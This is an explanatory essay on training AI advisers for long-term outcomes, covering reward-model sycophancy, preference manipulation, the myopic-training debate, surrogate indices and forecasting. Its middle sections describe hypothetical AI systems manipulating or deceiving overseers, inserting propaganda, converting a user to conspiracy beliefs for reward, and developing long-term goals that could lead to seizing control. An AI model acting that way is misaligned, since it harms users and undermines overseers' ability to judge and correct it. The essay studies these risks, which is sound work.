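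Shapira and colleagues measured how often the bias occurs by using public reward models to score replies to many prompts that contained a mistake. For each prompt, they compared 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the best-scoring reply from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A developer could cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies, which would be one point in the example above. But this requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and training may also reward replies that exploit the detector's mistakes.

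People also seem to like being agreed with even when it harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet participants rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

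### When advice changes the person who approves

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. If they are right, someone who is using an AI to help find their values is about the worst person to oversee it, and the AI's advice may also change what that person approves of.

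*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person several possible states of mind, each with its own way of scoring the AI's actions. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would convert him into a believer. Bob now scores this at −100, but he would score it at +100 once converted. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in gets −100 for the first step and +100 for each later step. By the third step it is 100 points ahead, so training favours converting him.

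The obvious question is which Bob should do the scoring. The paper compares eight answers, including these five:

| Whose ratings count | What the AI does to Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment, added up over time | Converts him if there are at least three steps |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one step |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he began as one |
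| Bob at each moment, one step at a time | Leaves him alone, but keeps feeding a Bob who already believes |
| Every possible Bob, all of whom must prefer the AI's plan to inaction | Nothing |

Training one step at a time, as MONA does, helps in this example because the first step loses 100 points. It doesn't help with clickbait, which earns clicks immediately and damages a reader's trust only later, so a short-sighted system learns to serve it and a far-sighted one might not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that shortening the horizon removes some reasons to influence people but hides the harm of other influence. All eight answers have flaws, but Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

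The timing of the rating matters too. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to scoring by Bob at the end, because people rate a reply after reading it. When someone asks an AI in January whether to leave her career, myopic training removes any reward for advice that makes her easier to please in June. But she rates the advice after reading the argument for it, so training still rewards persuasion that works while she reads.

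One proposal is to limit how much the adviser may change her preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with how they would have developed under a baseline. It limits both the total difference over time and the size of any single step. This would catch a rapid conversion like Bob's. But the limits measure only the size of a change, and a good conversation about one's values might change them as much as a manipulative one. Someone also has to choose the baseline. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that people are likely to trust an assistant more if it follows their values closely, which gives it more influence over those values, so the advisers people have most reason to trust could reach the total limit soonest.

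*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

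The team found no confirmed case of someone whose value judgements had changed for the worse. But their method could confirm one only if the user noticed the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may see nothing wrong. Christiano raised the same worry about whole societies when he spoke to Filan in 2021. He said that people who have taken a bad path are "by construction now happy" with where they are, and that nobody outside is there to correct them.

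### The dispute over myopic training

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder without making the AI clearly safer. If an agent sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent. Under myopic training, she has to decide immediately whether sending the email was a good idea. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded that somebody has to predict the long-run effects, because nobody can wait a century to give feedback on one action. Ngo had already conceded this for plans that take years or decades, so his objection is strong for tasks like sending emails but much weaker for the policing adviser.

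Ngo also gave a mathematical argument. Take any approval function M, which gives a rating to action a in situation s. Then define an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

The second term is the rating of the best action available in the next situation, s′, discounted by γ as before. If γ is 1, the panel rates foot patrols at 7, and it will rate the best plan next month at 5, then the converted reward for the patrols is 7 − 5 = 2. Ordinary training adds the later rewards, which come to 5 if the adviser keeps choosing well, for a total of 7 again. Every approval function therefore has an ordinary reward that favours the same behaviour.

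The algebra is right, as Shah agreed, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally risky in practice. A city using ordinary training would base rewards on recorded crime, not on a quantity worked backwards from a panel's ratings. Ngo's result also assumes that the agent can't influence the ratings. It does show that the safety has to come from the overseer's judgement, which is the basis of Shah's case for approval. His example was a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets. A person asked to approve each move would not have approved the circling.

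Ngo's third argument is about manipulation. Suppose an AI writes novels one paragraph at a time and plans to slip in pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book. If her prediction is detailed enough, she reads the propaganda in it, comes to like it and rewards the plan. If her prediction is too vague to include the propaganda, Ngo argues, it is also too vague to train an AI for difficult work. Someone supervising the design of a rocket, for example, would need to foresee the particular nuts and bolts.

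How much this matters depends on how much detail the overseer needs to judge a plan. A panel can doubt that new guidance on recording crimes will make anyone safer without imagining the favorable crime report it would produce in June. But to judge a plan for rocket parts, an overseer may have to take in all of its consequences.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, examined a related proposal supported by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which people audit a random sample of an AI's proposed steps before it carries them out. Byrnes expected the AI to start by explaining why each step is useful. He thought training would then make the explanations more elaborate, turning them into subtle manipulation and eventually disinformation wherever auditors couldn't check them. Karnofsky replied that making a step look better than it is does not lead to an AI seizing control. Byrnes accepted this,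 and it seems right. But it is less reassuring for the city, which wants to avoid a decade of oversold patrol plans.

Byrnes was more worried that long-term goals would develop anyway. An auditor cares about the future, so an AI has to form expectations about the future to predict what the auditor will approve. Wanting certain long-term results would usually help the AI score well, so training might strengthen those wants. They would become dangerous only in an unfamiliar situation where the auditor would no longer approve of acting on them, and by then it could be too late for a correction. Shah and Ngo agree that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted thinking, and MONA's theorem covers only the training. Karnofsky was more hopeful that removing the reward for grabbing power would be a large part of the solution.

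They also disagreed about how much the method limits what an AI can achieve. Byrnes compares the trained AI to an employee who believes that the world will end the moment he presses Send, and that his boss will then judge the email. The employee cares only about how his next step looks, not whether the project succeeds. Suppose the project is to build an aeroplane, and the best next step is to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To reward that step, the auditor has to recognise it among perhaps a million similar questions that would achieve nothing, and she could have to redo much of the project to do so. Longer audits with AI help would reduce the problem, but Byrnes doubts they would remove it. He accepts that the method may not hold back today's systems, which aren't very good at working things out for themselves. A monthly policing plan is also easier to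 judge without context than one email in the middle of an engineering project.

In 2026 Byrnes revisited approval-directed agents and was more sympathetic to them. An agent that wants a high rating later has a reason to deceive the overseer who will give it. But if the overseer *as she is now* judges the plan, she will give any plan to deceive her a low rating. Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, but the Hugh he imagines while planning the trick is appalled, so Alex drops the idea.

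A real person can't judge billions of an AI's half-formed plans, so the AI would need a learned imitation of her. Byrnes warns that the imitation may come to differ from the real person, and that it can't evaluate an idea in physics that she wouldn't understand. A reader added that if imagined approval stops matching what is good, no feedback will correct it. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution.

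### What AI helpers can add

Most defenders of approval don't expect the overseer to work alone. Shah's answer to Ngo was that the overseer, with help, should be *more* capable than the agent in training. There are several ways to arrange this:

- **Amplification** splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to AI assistants and lets a person combine the answers. One assistant might check the staffing costs of a patrol plan while another looks for cities that tried something similar.
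- **Debate** has two AIs argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors.
- **Critique** has an AI list the flaws in a proposal before a person rates it.

Any of these could help the panel with the incident reports. An assistant that has read all the reports could point out that assaults fell only at stations that had changed their forms, and the panel could then check a few files. The panel wouldn't need to know everything the adviser knows, as long as its helpers brought up whatever mattered.

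The difficulty then lies in meeting that proviso. An AI may have learned from thousands of cases that an action tends to work, with no short explanation that a helper could pass on. People can then only accept the idea and see what happens, as with Move 37, or give it up. Christiano's example is a particle accelerator design supported by physics nobody can follow. Slow results are also a problem for debate. Ngo expected debate to work much better when the judge can refer to what later happened, but the policing panel can't do that for ten years.

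The helpers must also be free of the biases they are supposed to correct. Sharma and colleagues tested this for the simplest kind of helper, a reward model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to distort the user's beliefs or take over their decisions. A debate or a written critique might have done better than this single scorer, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested those methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

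## When can early signs stand in for a result years away?

A panel that rates a policing plan has to imagine what the plan will lead to, but a city can instead estimate this from old records. If enough districts measured public trust one year after a reform and safety ten years after it, a statistician can work out how much safer districts usually were after ten years for each extra point of trust after one. The city then tries its own reform for a year, measures trust, and uses the predicted ten-year safety as the adviser's reward.

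A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later result. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades. For example, a trial of a cancer drug may record whether tumours shrink, because finding out how long patients live takes years longer.

### What a surrogate has to do

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Trust may go along with later safety because prosperous districts tend to have both. A campaign that raises trust in a poor district doesn't make the district prosperous, so a city relying on the old pattern could expect a safety improvement that never comes. The city can use trust as a stand-in for safety only if a reform's *effect* on trust predicts its effect on safety.

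The statistician Ross Prentice gave a condition for this in 1989:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is the action, Y is the late result, S is the set of early signs, and X is whatever the city knew beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". So once someone knows the early signs and the starting point, learning whether the action took place doesn't improve their prediction of the late result. If two districts started out alike and both score 60 for trust a year later, then under Prentice's condition their expected level of safety in ten years is the same, even if only one had the reform.

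The condition fails if the action affects the late result in a way the early signs don't capture, as when a reform also slows emergency responses. It also fails if something unmeasured affects both the early signs and the late result. A district that reached 60 without a campaign is probably richer than one that needed a campaign, so knowing whether there was a campaign still helps predict later safety.

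Few single measurements are likely to meet this condition, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their surrogate index is the average late result among past cases with the same early signs and the same starting point:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) explain the calculation in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* with a trial that gives cash to the parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether more of the children will finish high school, but the children are only ten. They use older records of other children to fit a formula that uses school enrolment, test scores and height at age ten to predict graduation. They apply the formula to every child in the trial. The estimated effect of the cash is the average prediction for children whose parents received it, minus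 the average for the rest. The older records don't have to show who received cash.

The method also needs a fair comparison between those who had the action and those who didn't, which random assignment provides. And the link between early signs and late results must be the same in the new setting as in the old records. Athey and colleagues call this comparability and say researchers rarely state it. Researchers can't tell from the two datasets whether Prentice's condition and comparability hold, because neither dataset contains both the action and the late result.

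Even then, the index addresses only the delay, because it predicts whatever long-term result the old records contain, such as reported crime. The method is even harder to apply to an AI that helps people work out their values, because there may be no records of what advice people took and whether they were glad of it ten years later.

### How the index can get the direction wrong

Suppose past data show that each point of public trust adds 0.5 points to later safety. The adviser proposes a publicity drive, which raises trust by 10 points. To pay for it, the city takes officers off emergency calls, which directly lowers safety by 8 points.

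- The index predicts 0.5 × 10 = +5.
- The true effect is 5 − 8 = −3.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The action improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate leads to better results, yet the action makes the result worse. Training on the index would reward the adviser with 5 points for making the city less safe. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because records from another thousand districts would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but leave the prediction at +5.

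A second early sign might help. If the drive makes officers 4 minutes slower to arrive and, judging by past data, each extra minute lowers safety by 2 points, an index that includes response times gives 5 − 8 = −3, which is correct. Athey and colleagues make the same argument about advertising. A clickbait advert gets many clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so clicks alone would overstate its sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. But somebody has to think of measuring whatever causes the harm, and the most worrying side effects are often the ones nobody expected.

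The index could also give the wrong estimate for the drive even if the drive had no side effects. Perhaps trust rose in the old records because officers were solving more cases, and each point of trust gained from posters adds only 0.1 points of safety. The true effect would then be +1 instead of +5. Comparability would fail here because the drive raised trust in a different way than in the old records.

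### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside County, 4,405 people were offered the programme and 1,040 were denied it. Nine years of records showed that the programme had raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The team tried to estimate this average effect from early data, without using the late results. For past data, they used the records of 13,725 people in three other counties, ignoring which of them had been in the programme.

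| Early data used | Average effect so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's benefits faded, so anyone who assumed that the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by almost a factor of two. The index allowed for fading because the other counties' records showed how employment in the first six quarters related to employment over nine years. It was almost as accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

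The index also cut the standard error, a measure of how far chance could throw the estimate off, by 35% compared with using the real nine-year results. The error fell because the index leaves out much of the luck in the real results that has nothing to do with the programme, such as a factory closing in year seven. The standard error measures only chance, so it doesn't account for the possibility that Prentice's condition or comparability is false.

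The team had the hidden data, so they could check both Prentice's condition and comparability. With six quarters of early signs, knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction, as Prentice's condition requires. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early signs. This caused little error, probably because a shift that affects everyone about equally cancels out when the programme's participants are compared with the rest.

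Without these assumptions, the team could have learned very little from the early data. If they dropped Prentice's condition and kept comparability, the nine-year effect could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If they dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. The success also came under favourable conditions, since the past records were from the same programme in the same state. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-run results, so that the next job-training scheme could use one of them.

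### Choosing actions with the index

The policing adviser would have to choose the best of many actions, which is harder than estimating the effect of one programme. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used an index to choose which digital subscribers to offer a discount at *The Boston Globe*, a newspaper. A discount loses money on a reader who would have stayed anyway, and it can take years to pay off with one who would have left.

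In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose them at random but gave people who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance. The early signs were six months of payments and the number of articles each person read in 20 sections of the website. The team used older records to link these signs to revenue over three years. It then searched for the best way to decide who gets the discount based on each subscriber's characteristics.

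Yang and colleagues prove three results about such a search. V(π) is the true average result of a policy π, and Ṽ(π) is the average calculated from the index.

1. If random assignment, Prentice's condition and comparability all hold, Ṽ(π) = V(π) for every policy.
2. The policy that scores highest on the index is therefore the truly best one.
3. If the assumptions fail, the city or company loses something only where the index picks the wrong action. The total loss is the gap between the best action and the chosen one, averaged over everybody.

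The third result allows a weaker condition, called sign preservation. For every kind of person, the index only has to rank each pair of actions correctly. Suppose a discount is worth $30 with one reader, and the index estimates it at $10. The estimate is off by $20, but the reader still gets the discount and nobody loses anything. With another reader, the discount loses $5, and the index shows a gain of $3. This error is only $8, but it has the wrong sign, so the reader gets a discount that loses $5.

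This helps a newspaper with only one discount to offer. But a trained adviser can write any plan, so the index would have to correctly rank every pair of plans that training might compare. It already wrongly ranks the publicity drive above doing nothing. If the drive's direct harm were 4 instead of 8, its true effect would be +1 and its index would still be +5. That ranking would then be correct, but the index would also rank the drive above an honest reform whose index and true effect are both +3.

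After 18 months, Yang and colleagues could compare the policy they had learned from the index with one learned from real 18-month revenue. The index policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers. A policy that maximised revenue over the first few months did not detectably beat offering no discounts. The index was clearly better than this short-term measure, but it is less certain how closely it matched the policy learned from real revenue, because the interval includes losses near $24, which would be substantial.

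The team estimates that the approach was worth $4–5 million over three years, from policies worth about $1.7 million in the first experiment and $2.8 million in the second. They calculated both amounts with the index, so the total is a projection that would be wrong if the index were wrong.

The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and six offers, including a gift card and a plain thank-you email. The team deliberately kept some randomness in who got an offer. They resampled the first experiment's data many times and learned a new policy from each sample. If 80% of those policies would treat a certain subscriber, that person had an 80% chance of getting an offer. Five of the six offers were new, so the old data couldn't show which was best, and the team gave everyone picked for treatment one of the six at random. This randomness let them check whether the first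 experiment's findings still held. They found some evidence that readers' behaviour had changed since 2018, and they based the next policy on the second experiment alone.

Even an index that works only shortens the delay, because somebody still has to carry out the action and wait for the early signs. The six-round training run that would take 60 years with real results would still take nine years if each round waited 18 months for early signs. An index therefore suits a choice among a few policies that a city can try in many districts at once. It is much less useful for training an adviser from scratch, unless something else predicts the early signs too.

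### Tests across many experiments

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments in which Netflix tested 1,098 versions of its recommendation algorithms on random groups of members. The study used 14 days of viewing data to predict the result after 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

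That figure makes the index look better than it is. On the 63-day data, 79% of the results showed no clear effect, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The other figures are more useful. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79% also had a clear benefit on the 63-day data. The index found 65% of all the changes with a clear benefit, and it never favoured one that turned out to be clearly harmful. Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, which is feasible when each takes two weeks instead of nine.

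These were easy conditions, however. "Long-term" meant two months, and the index had to predict a 63-day average that included the first 14 days. The experiments also resembled one another. Netflix later developed a new early measure, and *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes testing it on 123 past experiments chosen for their similarity to the ones it would be used on.

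Other companies report much the same. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most thought effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run, though they agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. The exceptions they listed often involve the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook once switched off the parts of its ranking formula that hold back clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

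Social policy works more slowly and through more channels. Bernard and colleagues collected nine randomised trials of cash grants, deworming, psychotherapy and other help in poorer countries, with results 5 to 20 years later. They hid the late results, predicted them in ten ways, and compared the predictions with the actual results. All ten methods underestimated the benefits on average. The typical estimate was little more than half the true effect, with standard errors about half the usual size.

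This happened even though the team trained the index on the untreated people in each trial, which made comparability about as safe as it can be. They mainly blame the index for missing some of the ways a treatment affects income. Deworming, for example, may raise a child's adult income through more schooling, which the surveys recorded, and through better social skills, which they may not have. The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from almost zero to 0.92, but its size made no detectable difference to the error. A formula can predict income very well from things that the treatment doesn't change.

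Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That works when the routes the index misses help as much as those it captures, as they seem to have done in most of these trials, but not for the publicity drive, where the missed route does harm.

Training only compares attempts, so an index that halved every effect would do no harm. But the index may shrink some effects more than others. Suppose a mentoring scheme for teenagers would add 10 points of safety, mostly through skills that nobody measures, but scores only 2 on the index. Extra patrols would add 4 points and score 3. The adviser would learn to recommend patrols. Consistent with this, average errors in the nine trials were larger for complicated programmes than for simple ones, but with only 16 treatments the difference could be chance.

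### When the early sign improved and patients died

The best-known failure comes from medicine. Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of dying from heart problems. Three new drugs suppressed the extra beats very well, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would save lives. Fleming and DeMets report that more than 200,000 Americans a year came to take them before any trial had tested whether they did.

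The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) checked this by comparing the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had been able to suppress, so the surrogate had improved in the people who took them. The researchers stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

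The drugs probably do harm in a way that the count of extra beats doesn't capture. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026), they slow electrical signals through the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a far more dangerous rhythm. As with the publicity drive, the visible benefit comes with a larger hidden harm.

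The same review argues that doctors then applied CAST's finding of harm too broadly, to patients who weren't comparable to those in the trial. Most CAST patients had had a heart attack within the previous month, and many had poorly working hearts and untreated blockages. Yet cardiologists also avoided flecainide in many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered. Recent studies suggest that it may be safe for some of those patients, although most of that evidence is observational.

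### Why new kinds of action are the weak point

The successes all involved changes similar to earlier ones. The job programme resembled the programmes in the past records, and Netflix's new algorithms resembled its old ones. The platform experts agreed that a surrogate works well only among experiments of the same class, so an index built on changes to notifications could badly mislead a team that changes the ranking of posts. Yang and colleagues similarly caution that their own result might not hold if a newspaper tried very different offers.

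In medicine, the same early sign can be reliable for one treatment and misleading for another, and the sign alone doesn't show which. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, a newer drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall deaths by 30%.

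An adviser in training will drift towards unfamiliar actions that score well. Police departments have already tried the obvious reforms, which get modest scores on the index because they had modest effects. A much higher score has to come from something that moves the early signs far more than any past reform did. One participant in the platform workshop described a human version of this. A company finds that people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the company can no longer use it to tell who likes the product.

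According to the formula that Athey and colleagues derive, the error from poor comparability depends on how wrong the old link is for the new action and on how far the action moves the early signs. Suppose again that the index credits each point of trust with 0.5 points of safety, but trust won by publicity is worth only 0.1. A leaflet that raises trust by 2 points scores 1.0 when it should score 0.2. A year of free concerts hosted by the police raises trust by 40 points and scores 20 when it should score 4. Training would heavily favour the concerts, where the error is 20 times as large.

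Old records also contain the least data on the largest effects. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop an experiment early when its impact is very large, whether good or bad, so few such cases have a long-run result. An index that scores an extreme plan is therefore extrapolating well beyond its data.

The city could restrict the adviser to kinds of action that the records cover, but it would then lose unusual good ideas along with unusual bad ones, much as it would with a sceptical panel. Fleming and DeMets recommend a middle course for drugs: use surrogates to decide which treatments deserve a long trial, then measure the real outcome in that trial. The city could similarly use the index to shortlist policing plans and test the unfamiliar ones in randomly chosen districts, as the *Globe* did with its new offers. The final answer would still take ten years. In the meantime,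 a person who hears about the concerts can guess that trust won this way won't last. That is a reason to ask a forecaster as well as use a formula, at least while the adviser hasn't learned to influence the forecaster.

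## How good are long-range forecasts, and what happens when an AI is trained to satisfy one?

A forecaster can consider things missing from a city's old records, such as the common-sense view that trust won with free concerts won't last. Before the city rewards its AI adviser based on forecasts, it needs to know how accurate they are ten years ahead, and whether they would stay accurate once the adviser is trained to score well on them.

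### Questions that resolve within months

AI systems now do about as well as the best people on questions whose answers are only months away. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest open to people and machines. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

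A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always answered 50% would score 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8, so even the best scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

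The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones, so comparing them depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, partly for this reason. It has not found AI to be as good in its own client work, though that sample is small. It also points to the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by 2026.

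All these contests rely on questions whose answers are known soon. A typical Metaculus question from spring 2026 asked how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, and a system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. The results give little idea of how well AI can predict whether a city's residents will feel safe in 2036.

Forecasters who do well in general can still do badly on one subject. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year, and then it solved one. Anyone predicting what policing will be like in ten years also has to predict AI progress.

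### Questions that take decades to resolve

Evidence about longer periods is scarce because the forecasts had to be collected decades ago. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to become a declared nuclear power. The 1997 group also estimated the likelihood of 40 possible changes to national borders.

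The team used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score | Added error for each further year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
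| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons also beat a formula that was given in advance the number of countries that would change status in each period. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters, although both groups beat the equivalent formula. Some things are therefore predictable decades ahead, but you can't tell which from a forecaster's credentials.

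The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters what they call "a sporting chance". Public trust in the police can collapse within a week of one shooting, so it is probably harder to predict. But the forecasters spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions, and a city could pay its forecasters to spend longer.

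Old forecasts that weren't designed to be scored are even less helpful. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that they are often too vague to mark right or wrong, because they concern technologies or measures that people hadn't yet clearly defined. The city would have to decide now exactly what its survey will ask in ten years, and hope the questions still mean the same thing to residents.

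One thing the city can check without waiting is whether forecasts for different periods fit together. If the chance of an event is f in each year, and the years are independent, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A forecaster who sees a 5% chance of a major police scandal in any one year should see about a 40% chance over ten years. If they also give 5% for the ten years, their forecasts are inconsistent. But even consistent forecasts could all be too low.

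### Predicting what an action will achieve

The nuclear forecasts were about how the world would turn out, but to train the adviser, the city needs to know how much difference a plan would make. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal, calls the first kind state forecasts and the second impact forecasts, and says most research has covered state forecasts. The study that followed collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven randomised trials that had measured effects at least five years later. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people, so there is some skill in predicting long-run effects.

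*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts for 100 research projects. People overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. The city would therefore do better to average many forecasts than to trust the most confident forecaster. As with the surrogate index, the errors would matter in training only if they were larger for some plans than for others, for example if forecasters were especially optimistic about fashionable reforms.

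AI forecasters face an extra difficulty here. Suppose someone asks what share of residents will feel safe in ten years *if* the city hires 200 more officers. Cities tend to hire when crime is rising, so learning that the city hired is also a sign of trouble. In this example, a crime wave and a calm decade are equally likely:

| | Chance that the city hires | Feel safe if it hires | Feel safe if it doesn't |
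|---|---|---|---|
| Crime wave | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| Calm decade | 20% | 75% | 70% |

Hiring raises the share by 5 points whether or not there is a crime wave. But when the city hires, there is a crime wave four times out of five, so the average share is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 75 = 51%. When the city doesn't hire, the average is 64%. A perfectly accurate forecaster would predict 51% and 64%, and an adviser rewarded according to those forecasts would learn to recommend against hiring.

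The adviser's recommendation can be a sign of trouble. If the adviser usually proposes hiring when it predicts a crime wave, a forecaster that has learned this pattern will lower its forecast when given the proposal.

According to Alexander, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest asking for many forecasts and combining them. An AI could predict safety with and without hiring for each combination of crime trends, budgets and other conditions, then compare the forecasts that differ only in hiring. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to work through but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can't account for conditions that nobody thought to include.

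AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at "if" questions than the best superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually. They are now testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Unlike with a real city, a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it causes.

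Completed trials offer a test closer to real policy. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) pairs public descriptions of planned studies with the effects later reported in 39 papers, so researchers can ask an AI to predict the effects from the plans. Most of the studies are randomised trials, which removes the problem in the hiring example. But the city would still be using its forecaster for a later period than the one it was tested on. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) notes that the conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect change over time, so even a well-measured effect may not carry over. For example, body cameras may have less effect once bystanders are filming too.

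### Forecasts that change the result

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but a published forecast of a city's safety may affect whether families move there and shops open. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this performative prediction in a 2020 paper of that name. Suppose the city publishes a forecast that p% of residents will feel safe, and people's reactions to it make the actual figure

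30 + 0.5 × p

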